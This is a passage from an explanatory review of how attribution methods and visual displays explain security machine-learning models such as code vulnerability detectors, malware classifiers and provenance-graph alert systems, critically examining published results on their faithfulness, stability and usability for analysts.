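Node scores alone do not show how nodes affect each other's scores. Egea and colleagues therefore remove one node at a time, run Illuminati again and record how much every other score changes:

M(i, j) = |score of node j in the full graph − score of node j without node i|

If the lookup has a score of 0.5 and removing EPERM lowers it to 0.1, the entry in the row for EPERM and the column for the lookup is 0.4. The display shows the matrix as a heatmap, with red for large changes and blue for small ones. A row with a lot of red belongs to a node that affects many other scores.

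Egea and colleagues compared two networks on the vulnerable version of `param_get_mode`. For the network trained only on original functions, the largest score changes centred on the error code EPERM. Removing `mode` or the lookup, where the flaw is, had little effect. For the network trained on equal amounts of original and edited code, removing the list of names or the lookup changed the scores of related nodes considerably. They conclude that the first network had learned a shortcut, since an error code doesn't determine whether input validation is missing.

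The conclusion fits the first network's errors. EPERM appears in both versions of the function, so a network that relied on it could not tell them apart, and the first network labelled both functions benign in 95.4% of the test pairs. But the two heatmaps may explain different predictions. The first network found only 3.6% of the vulnerable functions in the test, so it very probably labelled this one benign. If so, its heatmap explains a "benign" label, while the other network's heatmap probably explains a "vulnerable" one.

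The matrix also measures changes in the scores, not in the prediction, so a node could alter many scores without much affecting the network's output. Replacing EPERM with another error code and checking whether the prediction changes would be a more direct test. Some of the changes in the scores may even be due to chance, because Illuminati uses random numbers when it learns its masks, and two runs on the same graph may give slightly different scores. The matrix is also slow to calculate, since a graph with 50 nodes requires 51 runs of Illuminati.

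### What Egea and colleagues measured

Egea and colleagues trained 11 networks on different mixtures of original and edited code, from all original to all edited, and tested them on the same pairs. The table gives the results for five of them. A pair counts as correct only if the network labels both functions correctly. To find the lowest group accuracy, they sorted the functions into four clusters by the network's internal representation, divided each cluster by true label, and took the accuracy of the worst group.

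| Original/edited code in training | Accuracy | Correct pairs | Lowest group accuracy | Distance between classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 51.8% | 4.5% | 0.7% | 0.00061 |
| 90/10 | 86.7% | 74.1% | 70.5% | 0.00073 |
| 60/40 | 97.8% | 93.7% | 87.0% | 0.00010 |
| 50/50 | 96.0% | 95.8% | 85.5% | 0.00160 |
| 0/100 | 79.9% | 41.5% | 50.3% | 0.00099 |

The paper's main claims are that accuracy rose from 51.8% to 97.8% and correct pairs from 4.5% to 95.8%. The 60/40 network had the best accuracy and the 50/50 network had the most correct pairs, though both did well on both measures.

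The improvement is large largely because the 100/0 network was a weak starting point. It trained on only about 340 different vulnerable functions, each repeated about 32 times to balance the two labels. It then labelled almost everything benign, which gives an accuracy of about 50% when half the test functions are vulnerable. About 97% of the vulnerable functions in the dataset are also GPT-4o-mini's edits, and only the other networks had trained on code like this. The results therefore don't show how much better those networks are at finding mistakes made by programmers.

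The dataset also allows a shortcut. A detector that could recognise GPT-4o-mini's edits but not vulnerabilities could label all edited code vulnerable and all original code benign. It would label about 96.9% of pairs correctly and get both labels wrong in the other 3.1%, where the original code is the vulnerable version.

The 50/50 network's results look much like this. It reversed 3.8% of the pairs, labelled both functions vulnerable in 0.4%, and got the rest right. The mixed training data repeats the rarer cases, which should discourage the shortcut, but a network could memorise a few hundred repeated functions and use the shortcut for the others. The 60/40 network reversed no pairs, so the shortcut can't explain its errors in the same way. Separate results for the pairs that began with a real vulnerability would help settle the question, but Egea and colleagues do not report them.

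The two main measures are also inconsistent. On a test of complete pairs, accuracy must equal the share of correct pairs plus half the share of pairs in which both functions got the same label. This holds for the 50/50 network, but for the 0/100 network the sum is 70.5%, while the reported accuracy is 79.9%. The two measures may come from different runs or slightly different sets of functions.

Egea and colleagues also introduced two measures of the attributions. One is the variance within a class, or how much the scores differ among functions with the same label. They regard a low variance as a sign of consistent reasoning. The variance hardly changed between the 100/0 and 50/50 networks, falling from 0.01103 to 0.01061 for benign functions and rising from 0.01027 to 0.01030 for vulnerable ones.

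The distance between classes compares the average scores of benign functions with those of vulnerable functions. The 50/50 network had the highest distance, 0.00160, which Egea and colleagues take as evidence that balanced training improves the explanations. But the 60/40 network, which had the best accuracy, had a distance of only 0.00010. The second-highest distance, 0.00099, belonged to the 0/100 network, which was right only 79.9% of the time. The 100/0 network missed almost every vulnerability, yet it had a higher distance than seven of the other ten networks.

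If the distance measured the quality of the reasoning, it should not fall to a sixteenth of its value when the share of original code rises from 50% to 60% and accuracy improves slightly. Only one network was trained per mixture, so the high value at 50% could be an accident of a single training run. That value is also tiny compared with the differences among functions of the same class, which have a standard deviation of about 0.1 (a variance of about 0.01). It is also unclear what an average over functions means, because the tenth node may be a variable in one function and a function call in another.

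### Using the display on new code

None of these measurements involved analysts using the display, and Egea and colleagues report no test of whether it helps anyone find a flaw or notice a wrong prediction. They used it to inspect the networks and compare training mixtures, and it is better suited to that work than to triage.

The display shows correct predictions in green and wrong ones in red, so a developer with a labelled dataset can find errors quickly and examine the scores behind them. But this colouring requires the true label, which an analyst reviewing new code does not have. The analyst also cannot compare the new function with a counterfactual unless someone edits the function and checks that the edit adds or removes a vulnerability.

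The positive subgraph has the same problem, because VISION adds nodes until the network gives the correct label. A version for analysts could stop when the network gives the same label as it did for the full graph, which is how He and colleagues tested Illuminati's subgraphs. This would work on new code, but a wrong prediction would also come with a small subgraph that appears to support it.

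## Which design choices change what the analyst sees?

Attribution methods produce numerical scores, and a developer chooses how strongly to colour each score, how to combine token scores into line scores, and which scores to hide. These choices can change which parts of the input stand out, even when the scores are the same.

### Colour scales

A display that scales colours separately for each file can hide differences between files. Suppose the highest token score is 0.40 in one flagged file and 0.02 in another. Both tokens get the darkest red, so they look equally important to the analyst, although one score is 20 times the other.

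A fixed scale avoids this. In an experiment on how people read coloured text, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, 2023) divided every score by 0.405, the highest in their data. On that scale, a token with a score of 0.40 gets 99% of the full colour and one with 0.02 gets 5%. But a fixed scale can hide explanations spread over many tokens. If 200 tokens each raise the output by 0.004, together they raise it by 0.8, yet each gets only 1% of the full colour and the file looks blank.

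Sequence Salience, a Google tool for investigating why a language model gave a particular response, leaves part of this choice to the user. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) describes a control that can emphasise the highest scores or increase the contrast when scores are spread out. The user then has to remember the setting when comparing two inputs. Printing the highest score beside the colour scale would help with any of these designs.

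People don't read colours as exact values. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked 50 crowdworkers to rate from 1 to 7 how important a coloured word was to a model. Colour strength had by far the largest effect on the ratings. But participants gave a word of the same colour a lower rating when more of the other words in the sentence were darker, and some treated very light colours as no colour. They also rated longer words as more important, up to about eight characters. In a later experiment, replacing the colours with bars removed the effect of word length but not that of the other words' scores.

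A word's neighbours can also change how important it seems. When Jacovi and colleagues used random scores, a darker word could make the word to its right seem more important if the two formed a phrase, such as "New York", and less important if they didn't. The participants in both studies were laypeople reading ordinary sentences, so the effects may differ for analysts reading code.

### From tokens to lines

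A reviewer needs to know which line to look at, so a display may combine the token scores on each line. The ranking depends on how it does this:

| Line | Token scores | Sum | Maximum | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Twenty tokens at 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| B | One token at 0.15, four at 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

Line A ranks first by sum, while line B ranks first by maximum and by mean. If line B had twenty tokens instead of five, its mean would fall to 0.0075 and line A would rank first by mean too.

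Summing token scores into line scores suits Shapley values, because the total stays the same. Taking the maximum suits an analyst who wants to find the most influential token. But combining scores can't restore information that the token scores lack. If occlusion gives two calls to `gets` a score of 0 each, as in the earlier example, a line containing both also gets 0 from the sum, the maximum and the mean.

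Graph models need more steps to score lines of code, and each step can distort the result. *Learning-based Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Ni, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used GNNExplainer to score the edges of a code graph and combined the scores of each node's incoming edges into a node score. It then gave that score to every token in the node, added up the token scores on each line and kept the ten highest-scoring lines. A six-token node that scores 0.05 therefore adds 0.30 to its line, more than a one-token node that scores 0.20.

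Ni and colleagues found that function calls and field accesses, which read part of a larger data structure, made up more than half of the statements in the top ten lines. They took this as evidence of what the models focus on, but the count doesn't correct for line length or frequency. Lines with function calls are often long, which favours them when scores are summed, and they are common in any C program.

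The text on the screen may also differ from the text the model received. Sequence Salience can group tokens into words, sentences, lines, paragraphs or a user-defined pattern, so a user could keep an identifier such as `buffer_size` whole. Tenney and colleagues acknowledge that long segments may look more important than their scores indicate, though they saw no major problem in their examples.

Text that the model never received is harder to display clearly. VISION, for example, removes literal values before its network processes the code. An analyst who sees no colour on the number in `char buf[100]` might conclude that the buffer's length made no difference to the prediction, even though the network never received that number. Token-based models also have a maximum input size, and any text beyond it has no score. A separate grey for text the model didn't receive would distinguish it from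 text with a score of 0.

### Signs, thresholds and cut-offs

Suppose a copy operation scores +0.35 towards "vulnerable" and a length check scores −0.30. A display with red for positive scores and blue for negative ones shows both the danger and the protection. A display that ignores the sign makes the check look almost as suspicious as the copy, and one that shows only positive scores hides the check. Adding up signed scores over a line can also make the line look blank, because +0.30 and −0.30 cancel out. Some methods provide no sign. One of the two methods in Sequence Salience measures only the size of the gradient, so its colours can't show whether a token raised or lowered the output.

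Many displays highlight only the k highest scores. If four tokens score 0.30, 0.29, 0.28 and 0.27, a limit of three hides a token that matters almost as much as the others. If they score 0.60, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, the same limit highlights two that hardly matter. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023) describe both problems in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*. They also note that a fixed threshold, such as 0.1, works badly for long inputs because individual scores tend to be smaller. For example, a total of 0.8 shared equally gives four tokens 0.2 each, which passes the threshold, but gives 40 tokens only 0.02 each, so none of them is highlighted.

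One alternative to a fixed limit on highlights is to choose the number separately for each input. This method highlights a token only if its score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the average for the input. If six consecutive tokens score 0.02, 0.20, 0.18, 0.03, 0.09 and 0.01, the average is about 0.088, so the method highlights the tokens with 0.20 and 0.09. A fixed limit of two would highlight those with 0.20 and 0.18. Skipping the 0.18 token makes sense in ordinary text, where neighbouring words often belong to the same phrase, but in code it could leave out the variable that makes a call dangerous. Negative scores are also a problem, because a strongly negative token gets no highlight and lowers the average the others must exceed.

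### What each kind of interaction is for

Interactive controls let the user look beyond one fixed picture. The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT), on which Google later built Sequence Salience, offers most of the common ones. It loads a model and a set of examples in a web browser, and Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020), in *The Language Interpretability Tool*, describe how developers can explore them. Each kind of interaction answers a different question:

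| Interaction | Question | Example in security |
|---|---|---|
| Linked views | How does the model perform on this group? | Select the emails from one campaign and see the accuracy for them |
| Filtering | Which inputs share this property? | Show only scripts that download a file |
| Detail on demand | Which parts moved this output? | Open the token scores for one email |
| Editing the input | What would change the output? | Delete a link and rerun the model |
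| Comparing two inputs | Why did the outputs differ? | Put a flagged script beside a similar one that passed |
| Comparing methods | Does the explanation depend on the method? | Show LIME and gradient scores for the same email |

Tenney and colleagues combined filtering, a linked results table, attribution scores and text edits in a case study of a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. They filtered the data for the word "not" and found 56 reviews, and the table showed that the model had classified all of them correctly. They then opened one negative review, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", in which the attribution scores highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, while keeping "not" and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. The edits are better evidence than the highlighting because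 they show directly how the output changes.

Editing the input is harder with security data. Deleting a token from code may leave something that doesn't compile, and deleting the event that started a process leaves a log with no record of how the process started. The model's output may then change because the input is unrealistic rather than because the deleted part mattered. A safer edit keeps the input realistic, for example by replacing an unchecked copy with one that checks the length.

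Editing the prompt can also make the colours more focused without correcting the model's answer. In one example from Tenney and colleagues' work on Sequence Salience, a language model got a maths problem wrong, and the display spread the colours evenly over the numbers. Removing some annotations from the prompt concentrated the colours on the numbers that mattered, but the model still got the answer wrong.

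### Comparing attribution methods

How much two attribution methods disagree about an input depends partly on whether the display shows single tokens or longer phrases. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) gives a 13-token example in which no two of six methods chose the same four most important tokens, and 12 of the tokens appeared in at least one method's top four. But most methods chose at least one token in each of the same two verb phrases, and across the dataset the methods agreed more on phrases than on single tokens. For code, comparing whole expressions might similarly increase agreement.

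Highlighting more tokens also makes attribution methods seem to agree more. If an input has ten tokens and each method highlights nine, any two methods must share at least eight, even if their scores are random.

*Going Beyond Model-Centric XAI towards Human-Centric Explanations* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and Andrienko, 2026) presents a display that compares TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME side by side across a whole dataset. Each row is a feature, and each column is a range of its values. Red means values in that range push the model towards a class, and blue means they push it away. The size of the square in each cell shows how many if-then rules from the model use that range to predict the class. A large square in a dark red cell means the rules and the attributions agree, and one in a blue cell means they conflict.

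Kathirgamanathan and colleagues demonstrated their approach on the movements of fishing vessels, not on security data, and report no test with users. Their model of 100 decision trees classified vessels as moving forward, trawling, entering or leaving port, or anchoring. High speed counted toward forward movement in all three methods (TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and LIME). But low curvature (a nearly straight path) counted against forward movement in TreeSHAP and toward it in KernelSHAP, LIME and the rules. The researchers considered the majority result more credible because a vessel moving forward should follow a fairly straight path.

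That argument shows that the majority's explanation is more plausible, but not that it is more faithful. The model may have learned something odd about curvature, and TreeSHAP's scores may reflect this because it calculates them from the trees themselves. Changing the curvature of some examples and rerunning the model would be a better way to decide which explanation is more faithful.

The user can also change the number of value ranges, which can create or remove a conflict. If one range has an average score of +0.3 and the next has −0.3, merging them can produce a cell with no colour.

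### PROVEX and graphs of system activity

A busy server produces far more nodes and edges than a display can show, so someone has to decide what to leave out. *PROVEX* (Dhanuka and Rastogi, 2025) describes a system of the same name that explains alerts from KAIROS, a detector that works on graphs of processes, files and network connections. KAIROS learns what normal activity looks like, scores each event by how unexpected it is, and then looks for 15-minute windows with a lot of unexpected activity.

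For each window in an alert, PROVEX first scores the edges around the 25 most unexpected events. It then selects up to 20 suspicious nodes and explains their events in more detail. In a test on a recorded attack that lasted five windows, the first stage could therefore cover at most 125 events, while KAIROS had scored 10,833 events above its threshold. An analyst therefore can't assume that an event without an explanation was harmless.

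PROVEX labels an edge critical if its score is above about 0.7, moderate between 0.3 and 0.7, and probably irrelevant below 0.3. In the test, all three main steps of the attack were critical. A web server started a command shell (0.85), the shell accessed a file in a temporary folder (0.79), and it connected to an outside address (0.72). Removing these edges one at a time lowered the anomaly score by 78%, 52% and 41%. The three edges would look almost the same on a colour scale, although removing the first had nearly twice the effect of removing the last. Showing the measured drops would be more useful to the analyst.

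### Showing uncertainty

An attribution can itself be uncertain, especially when several parts of a graph could explain the same alert. One of the methods in PROVEX therefore learns a range of possible weights for each edge:

weight = S(μ + σε)

Here ε is a random number from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and S converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. The edge's score is S(μ), so it doesn't depend on σ, which measures the uncertainty. Any edge with μ = 1 scores 0.73 and counts as critical. Its weight usually stays between 0.71 and 0.75 if σ is 0.1, but if σ is 2, it commonly ranges from 0.27 to 0.95, which covers all three labels.

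PROVEX doesn't show the analyst which edges are uncertain. Dhanuka and Rastogi write that it calculates the variance of each edge but leaves it out of the final report, although their sample output has a field for it. They plan to draw uncertain edges with a fuzzy outline, but they had not yet built the dashboard or tested the explanations in a formal study with analysts.

The middle label, "moderate", can also mislead. During learning, part of the calculation pulls μ towards 0, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. An edge that has little effect on the model may therefore get this label only because nothing moved its score away from 0.5.

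Uncertainty about an edge is different from uncertainty about whether the alert is real. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* deals with the alert itself. It proposes an interface with a corrected confidence, a label for high, medium or low uncertainty, and a recommendation based on the cost of mistakes. If a missed attack costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the analyst should escalate when:

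confidence ≥ 1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 0.091

If missing an attack is 10 times as bad as escalating a false alarm, closing an alert with a confidence of 0.20 has an expected loss of 0.20 × 10 = 2, compared with 0.80 × 1 = 0.8 for escalating it. But the alert looks harmless to an analyst who thinks of 0.5 as the dividing line.

The evaluation of the proposed interface used fixed rules in place of human analysts. The rule for an interface that showed only a label escalated at a threshold of 0.5, while the rule for the proposed interface escalated at 0.091. For one of two detectors, the lower threshold reduced missed attacks from 27,400 to 77 and raised false alarms from 12,034 to 18,007. These changes came from the threshold and would have been the same whatever the interface displayed. A study with 40 students and practitioners is planned.

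The uncertainty labels also don't match the escalation threshold of 0.091. The interface labels a confidence between 0.45 and 0.55 as highly uncertain and escalates such alerts as a precaution, but they are so far above the threshold that it would escalate them anyway. It labels an alert at 0.09 "low uncertainty", even though a tiny change in confidence would reverse the recommendation.

### Time, training and clutter

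More detailed displays take longer to produce. The methods in PROVEX take between one and five seconds per event, and one explanation took about 30 seconds without a graphics processor. Dhanuka and Rastogi estimate tens of seconds per alert, but at their reported speeds, the first stage alone could take two to four minutes for an attack with five windows, unless PROVEX processes the windows in parallel. In 2020, LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once, fewer than the number of alerts some SOCs receive in a day.

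Users also need practice. In the English experiment by Schuff and colleagues, participants' ratings rose gradually over 150 sentences, even after allowing for the colours. In a German version, the increase levelled off about halfway through. An analyst may therefore come to read the same red differently during the first few dozen alerts. Training should also cover the controls, because an analyst who can change methods, scales and cut-offs may keep changing them until the display fits an existing suspicion. A fixed default view for every alert would make this less likely.

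Clutter is hard to reduce without hiding something important. The uncertainty method in PROVEX sometimes gave many edges moderate scores, and Dhanuka and Rastogi suggest showing only the top two edges when this happens. In the attack they tested, that limit would have hidden the shell's connection to the outside address.

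## Do the highlighted parts reflect what the model used?

Better colours and cut-offs can't correct scores that misrepresent the model. Researchers can test the scores without involving analysts by changing the input according to its scores, running the model again and measuring how the output changes.

### Removing the highlights, or keeping only them

In *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) defined two measures for models that read text:

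comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

Here r is the set of highlighted tokens and f is the model's output for its original label. If the model relied on the highlighted tokens, removing them should lower the output a lot, so high comprehensiveness is good. Keeping only those tokens should hardly change the output, so low sufficiency is good, although the name suggests the opposite.

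The two-token functions from earlier show why a test needs both measures. In each function, tokens A and B together raise the output from 0.1 to 0.9, but in one both tokens are necessary, while in the other either is enough.

| Function | Highlighted | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | A | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Both necessary | A and B | 0.8 | 0 |
| Either suffices | A | 0 | 0 |
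| Either suffices | A and B | 0.8 | 0 |

In the first function, highlighting only A gives a comprehensiveness of 0.7, close to the 0.8 for both tokens, so only the sufficiency score shows that the highlight is incomplete. In the second, highlighting only A gives perfect sufficiency, even though something other than A also supported the output, which can be seen only from the comprehensiveness score.

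The result also depends on how many tokens count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues therefore remove the highest-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the results. They repeat this with random scores, because removing almost any tokens can lower the output. For a model that classifies film reviews, LIME's scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for random scores.

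They also compared the scores with the words that people had marked as evidence. Attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each token, matched people's choices better than LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, where 1 is a perfect match). But their comprehensiveness was lower than LIME's, at 0.129. Someone choosing between the two by how sensible the highlights looked would probably have picked attention, the less faithful method. The more faithful method may not help people judge better either, since higher faithfulness did not go with higher human accuracy in a patch-tracing experiment described later.

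Another common test removes the parts gradually, starting with the highest score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) gives the formula:

deletion = ∫₀¹ f(x without the top fraction θ) dθ

This is the area under the curve of the model's output as tokens are removed, and a lower value is better because it means the output fell sooner. Suppose the model's output for a four-token input is 0.9. If removing the tokens in one method's order lowers the output to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area is 0.30. If another method's order gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the area is about 0.58, so the first order is better.

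Sarpong and Commey describe a weaker check, which compares the sum of the scores with the change in output from the baseline. Exact Shapley values and integrated gradients pass it by design. In the function where either token is enough, scores of 0.8 and 0 would pass, and so would 0.4 and 0.4, so a developer can't use the check to judge whether a method divides the credit well.

Different measures can also favour different methods on the same model. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compares several methods on 100 examples. In a medical triage task, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness (0.455). A new variant of SHAP had the best sufficiency and the smallest deletion area (0.180, compared with 0.194 for LIME). If a developer reports only one measure, that choice may determine which method looks best.

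### Inputs the model has never seen

The main objection to removal tests is that the output may change only because the input has become unrealistic, which is also a problem with manual edits. For example, deleting half the tokens from a C function leaves text unlike anything in the model's training data.

*AttributionLab* (2023) tests this problem on image networks in a controlled setting where the researchers knew which pixels mattered. When they replaced pixels with values absent from the training data, deletion and similar measures agreed much less with the known answer.

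One remedy is to remove the top-ranked features from the training data too, then retrain the model. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes this and several related approaches, such as adding randomly masked examples to the training data. The retrained model has then seen similarly altered inputs in training, but it may use different features from the original. For example, suppose a detector relied on one of two calls to `gets`. If the test removed that call, a retrained detector could learn to use the other and perform just as well, so the first call would look unimportant.

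*F-Fidelity* (2024) proposes fine-tuning, a shorter round of extra training, and reports that this greatly reduces the problem. But the fine-tuned model still differs slightly from the one in use. An organisation that can access its detector only through an API also usually can't retrain or fine-tune it.

Another approach keeps the model unchanged and makes the edits more realistic. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) uses a generator to rewrite the text instead of deleting words, and the edited texts stayed close to the tested language models' usual input. This is harder with code. For example, replacing an unchecked copy with a checked one keeps the function realistic but changes several tokens at once, so it tests those tokens as a group rather than each token's score.

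None of these remedies fully solves the problem, so a large difference between two methods that appears across several kinds of edit is better evidence than a small difference under only one.

### Six methods on four security models

Warnecke and colleagues applied the deletion test to the six methods whose speed they measured, using four neural networks. Two of the networks detect malicious Android apps, one from a list of features and the other from the app's instructions. The third detects malicious PDF files, and the fourth is VulDeePecker, the detector for C code. The networks' accuracy ranged from 0.908 to 0.994.

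They also tested stability by running each method several times on the same input and comparing the k features with the highest scores:

overlap = |T₁ ∩ T₂| / k

T₁ and T₂ are the lists from two runs. If two top-ten lists share four features, the overlap is 0.4. The table shows the results for three of the methods.

| Input | Deletion: integrated gradients | Deletion: LIME | Deletion: SHAP | Overlap: LIME | Overlap: SHAP |
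|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android features | 0.446 | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.480 | 0.257 |
| PDF features | 0.206 | 0.257 | 0.565 | 0.446 | 0.411 |
| Android instructions | 0.499 | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| C code | 0.574 | 0.571 | 0.869 | 0.446 | 0.440 |

Integrated gradients did best or nearly best on all four, and its overlap was always 1 because it involves no random sampling. LIME and SHAP create randomly altered copies of the input, so their scores change from run to run. LIME used only 500 copies, even for apps with hundreds of thousands of instructions. More copies should make the scores steadier but would take longer.

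Two lists of ten tokens picked at random from 50 would share two tokens on average, an overlap of 0.2. LIME's overlap on C code is higher, at 0.446, but an analyst who opened the same alert twice could still find that more than half of the top ten tokens had changed.

Graph explanations have a similar problem. Dhanuka and Rastogi found that small differences in a method's starting values could change which edges it selected, especially when several paths in the graph carried the same information.

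Stability alone is not evidence of faithfulness. A method that always highlighted the first ten tokens would have a perfect overlap and explain nothing.

Warnecke and colleagues also examined the highlights as an analyst would and concluded that those for VulDeePecker were hard to use. In one example, a function reserves space for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it. VulDeePecker replaces numbers with generic tokens before its network processes the code, and here the token `INT0` stands for both 50 and 100. An analyst who saw these tokens highlighted could easily think that the network had compared the two sizes, which it could not do.

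The network's limit of 50 tokens had also cut off most of the line that reserves the space. Many of the other highlights fell on semicolons, brackets and equals signs, which suggested to Warnecke and colleagues that the network had learned quirks of its training data. These scores could accurately reflect what the network used and still mislead analysts, because they interpret the scores using the original code.

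### When methods disagree

In the same example, integrated gradients highlighted `wmemset`, which fills a block of memory. LIME highlighted `memmove`, which makes the dangerous copy, and counted `wmemset` as evidence against a vulnerability. LIME's explanation is more plausible, but that doesn't mean it more accurately reflects what the model used.

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Modeling Explainability in Security Analytics*, found similar disagreement on a PDF malware classifier with an accuracy of 0.996. They listed the ten most relevant of its 135 features according to eight methods. They concluded that most gradient-based methods gave similar rankings, while perturbation-based methods, which alter the input and observe the output, gave very different ones. Comparing each published list with the one for integrated gradients gives a less tidy picture:

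| Method | Type | Features shared with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | Gradient-based | 10 |
| Gradient × input | Gradient-based | 8 |
| GradientSHAP | Gradient-based | 3 |
| Gradient alone | Gradient-based | 1 |
| SHAP | Perturbation-based | 6 |
| LIME | Perturbation-based | 1 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation-based | 1 |

SHAP agreed with integrated gradients more closely than two of the gradient-based methods did, while LIME and occlusion shared no features. Integrated gradients perfectly matched DeepLIFT, which compares activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input, but the two calculations are closely related, so the match is not independent confirmation.

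The differences would matter to an analyst. LIME ranked the number of JavaScript elements first, and malicious PDFs often contain JavaScript. The top three features for integrated gradients all described the position of images in the file.

Methods can even disagree about whether a feature counts for or against a label. Fan, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Trust Your Explanations?*, applied five methods to Android malware. For one app that the classifier labelled malicious, permission to read text messages scored +0.011 with LIME and −0.085 with SHAP. Because the methods' lists varied in length, Fan and colleagues measured agreement with:

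similarity = 2 × |T₁ ∩ T₂| / (|T₁| + |T₂|)

The average similarity was below 0.3 on every dataset. But two of the five methods return if-then rules, which often include features that the app lacks, so some of the disagreement comes from comparing different kinds of explanation.

Fan and colleagues also compared explanations of the same apps across nearly identical models, which had between 98 and 101 decision trees. LIME's lists had a similarity of about 0.85 in several of these tests, while LEMNA, a method designed for security, averaged less than 0.4. LIME was much less stable in Warnecke and colleagues' tests, so a stability figure may not apply to other models or settings.

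Attribution methods may disagree because they measure different things, as occlusion and Shapley values do, so disagreement doesn't prove that any of them is wrong. But an analyst who sees only the colours can't tell what they measure. Attackers can also manipulate explanations so that they no longer reflect the model, as Warnecke and colleagues note.

### SHAP and malware data

In experiments from September 2026, Mohseni and colleagues examined how much SHAP scores depend on the data as well as the detector. They trained two types of tree-based detector, LightGBM and XGBoost, on each of three collections of Windows program files: EMBER-2018, EMBER-2024 and BODMAS. All six detectors were strong, with a probability between 0.953 and 0.996 of ranking a random malicious file above a random harmless one.

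Mohseni and colleagues ran their duplicated-feature test only on EMBER-2018, pairing 20 features with exact copies. With LightGBM, the total attribution of the originals fell from 4.08 to 2.06, and the copies received 2.26. The loss of 49.5% is almost exactly the half that their theory predicts. When they varied the number of copies up to 100, the average loss was 44.6% for LightGBM and 37.9% for XGBoost. The XGBoost results were erratic. Some groups of features lost more than 80% of their attribution, while others briefly gained some.

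A feature could therefore drop out of an analyst's top-ten list just because the data contains two versions of it. But the experiment may show less about SHAP than Mohseni and colleagues suggest. They describe the detectors as fixed, yet they explain the results partly by how the trees choose between a feature and its copy. Trees make that choice during training, which suggests that they retrained the detectors with the copies included. The new detectors may have used the copies, in which case SHAP's attributions to them were correct.

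Mohseni and colleagues proved two other problems mathematically but did not test them directly. The first concerns the background data, the collection of files that SHAP uses to decide what an absent feature might have been. Suppose a detector uses only measurement B. When SHAP estimates absent measurements from those present, it gives an unused measurement R this score:

score of R = ½ × (average output for files with this value of R − average output for all files)

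Suppose the detector's average output for all files is 0.5. In one collection, files with this value of R average 0.8, so R gets an attribution of +0.15. In another, they average 0.3, so R gets −0.10. R's colour changes from red to blue, even though the detector and the file are the same and the detector doesn't use R.

The second problem is that SHAP fills in absent measurements from other files, which creates unrealistic mixtures. It might combine the randomness of a compressed file with the readable text of an uncompressed one, for instance. Mohseni and colleagues proved that whenever groups of features depend on each other, such mixtures follow a different pattern from real files. They found such dependence in all three collections. In EMBER-2018 and BODMAS, for example, measures of byte frequency, text and randomness were correlated, as expected of measurements taken from the same bytes.

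Like the deletion test, SHAP therefore has the weakness of running the detector on unrealistic inputs. The dependence measurements don't show how much these inputs change the scores for a typical file.

### Do the scores point to the flawed lines?

For code, researchers can also compare the scores with the known location of a flaw. Pintore, Piras and colleagues do this in *Evaluating Line-level Localization Ability of Learning-based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, a study from October 2025. They scale each line's score r to between 0 and 1, set g to 1 for flawed lines and 0 for the others, and calculate:

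alignment = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g)

Suppose the flawed line in a four-line function scores 0.4 and the others score 1.0, 0.3 and 0.1. The alignment is 0.4 / (1 + 1.0 + 0.3 + 0.1), or about 0.17, where 1 is a perfect result.

They trained three transformer detectors on each of three datasets and tested them on 18,864 functions from one of the datasets, BigVul. About 1,000 of these functions were vulnerable. Two detectors trained on BigVul found most of the vulnerable functions and raised few false alarms (F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93). But their alignment was only about 0.08 to 0.12, whether the line scores came from attention, integrated gradients or a third method.

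The detectors trained on a different dataset, Devign, had F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.13, hardly better than the 0.10 that a detector would get by labelling every function vulnerable. Yet the alignment between their attribution scores and the flawed lines was about 0.09 to 0.14, no worse than the successful detectors'. This suggests that the successful detectors' performance came from something other than the flaws.

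In one example, the flaw was an unchecked `strcpy`, but a detector trained on Devign gave a high score to a line with `memcpy`. Among the vulnerable functions in Devign, `strcpy` appears in only 36, while `memcpy` occurs 766 times. The detector may have learned to treat `memcpy` itself as a sign of danger.

Attributions can be faithful and still have low alignment. If a detector relies on the wrong lines, faithful scores should be highest on those lines, and alignment should be low. Alignment also falls when many other lines have moderate scores. If the flawed line scores 1 and 20 others score 0.4, the alignment is only 0.11, even though the flawed line ranks first. A sound detector may need some of those other lines, such as the one that sets a buffer's size. Finally, 426 of the vulnerable functions were too long for the detectors, which received only the beginning of each, and that part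 may not have included the flawed line.

### Finding shortcuts

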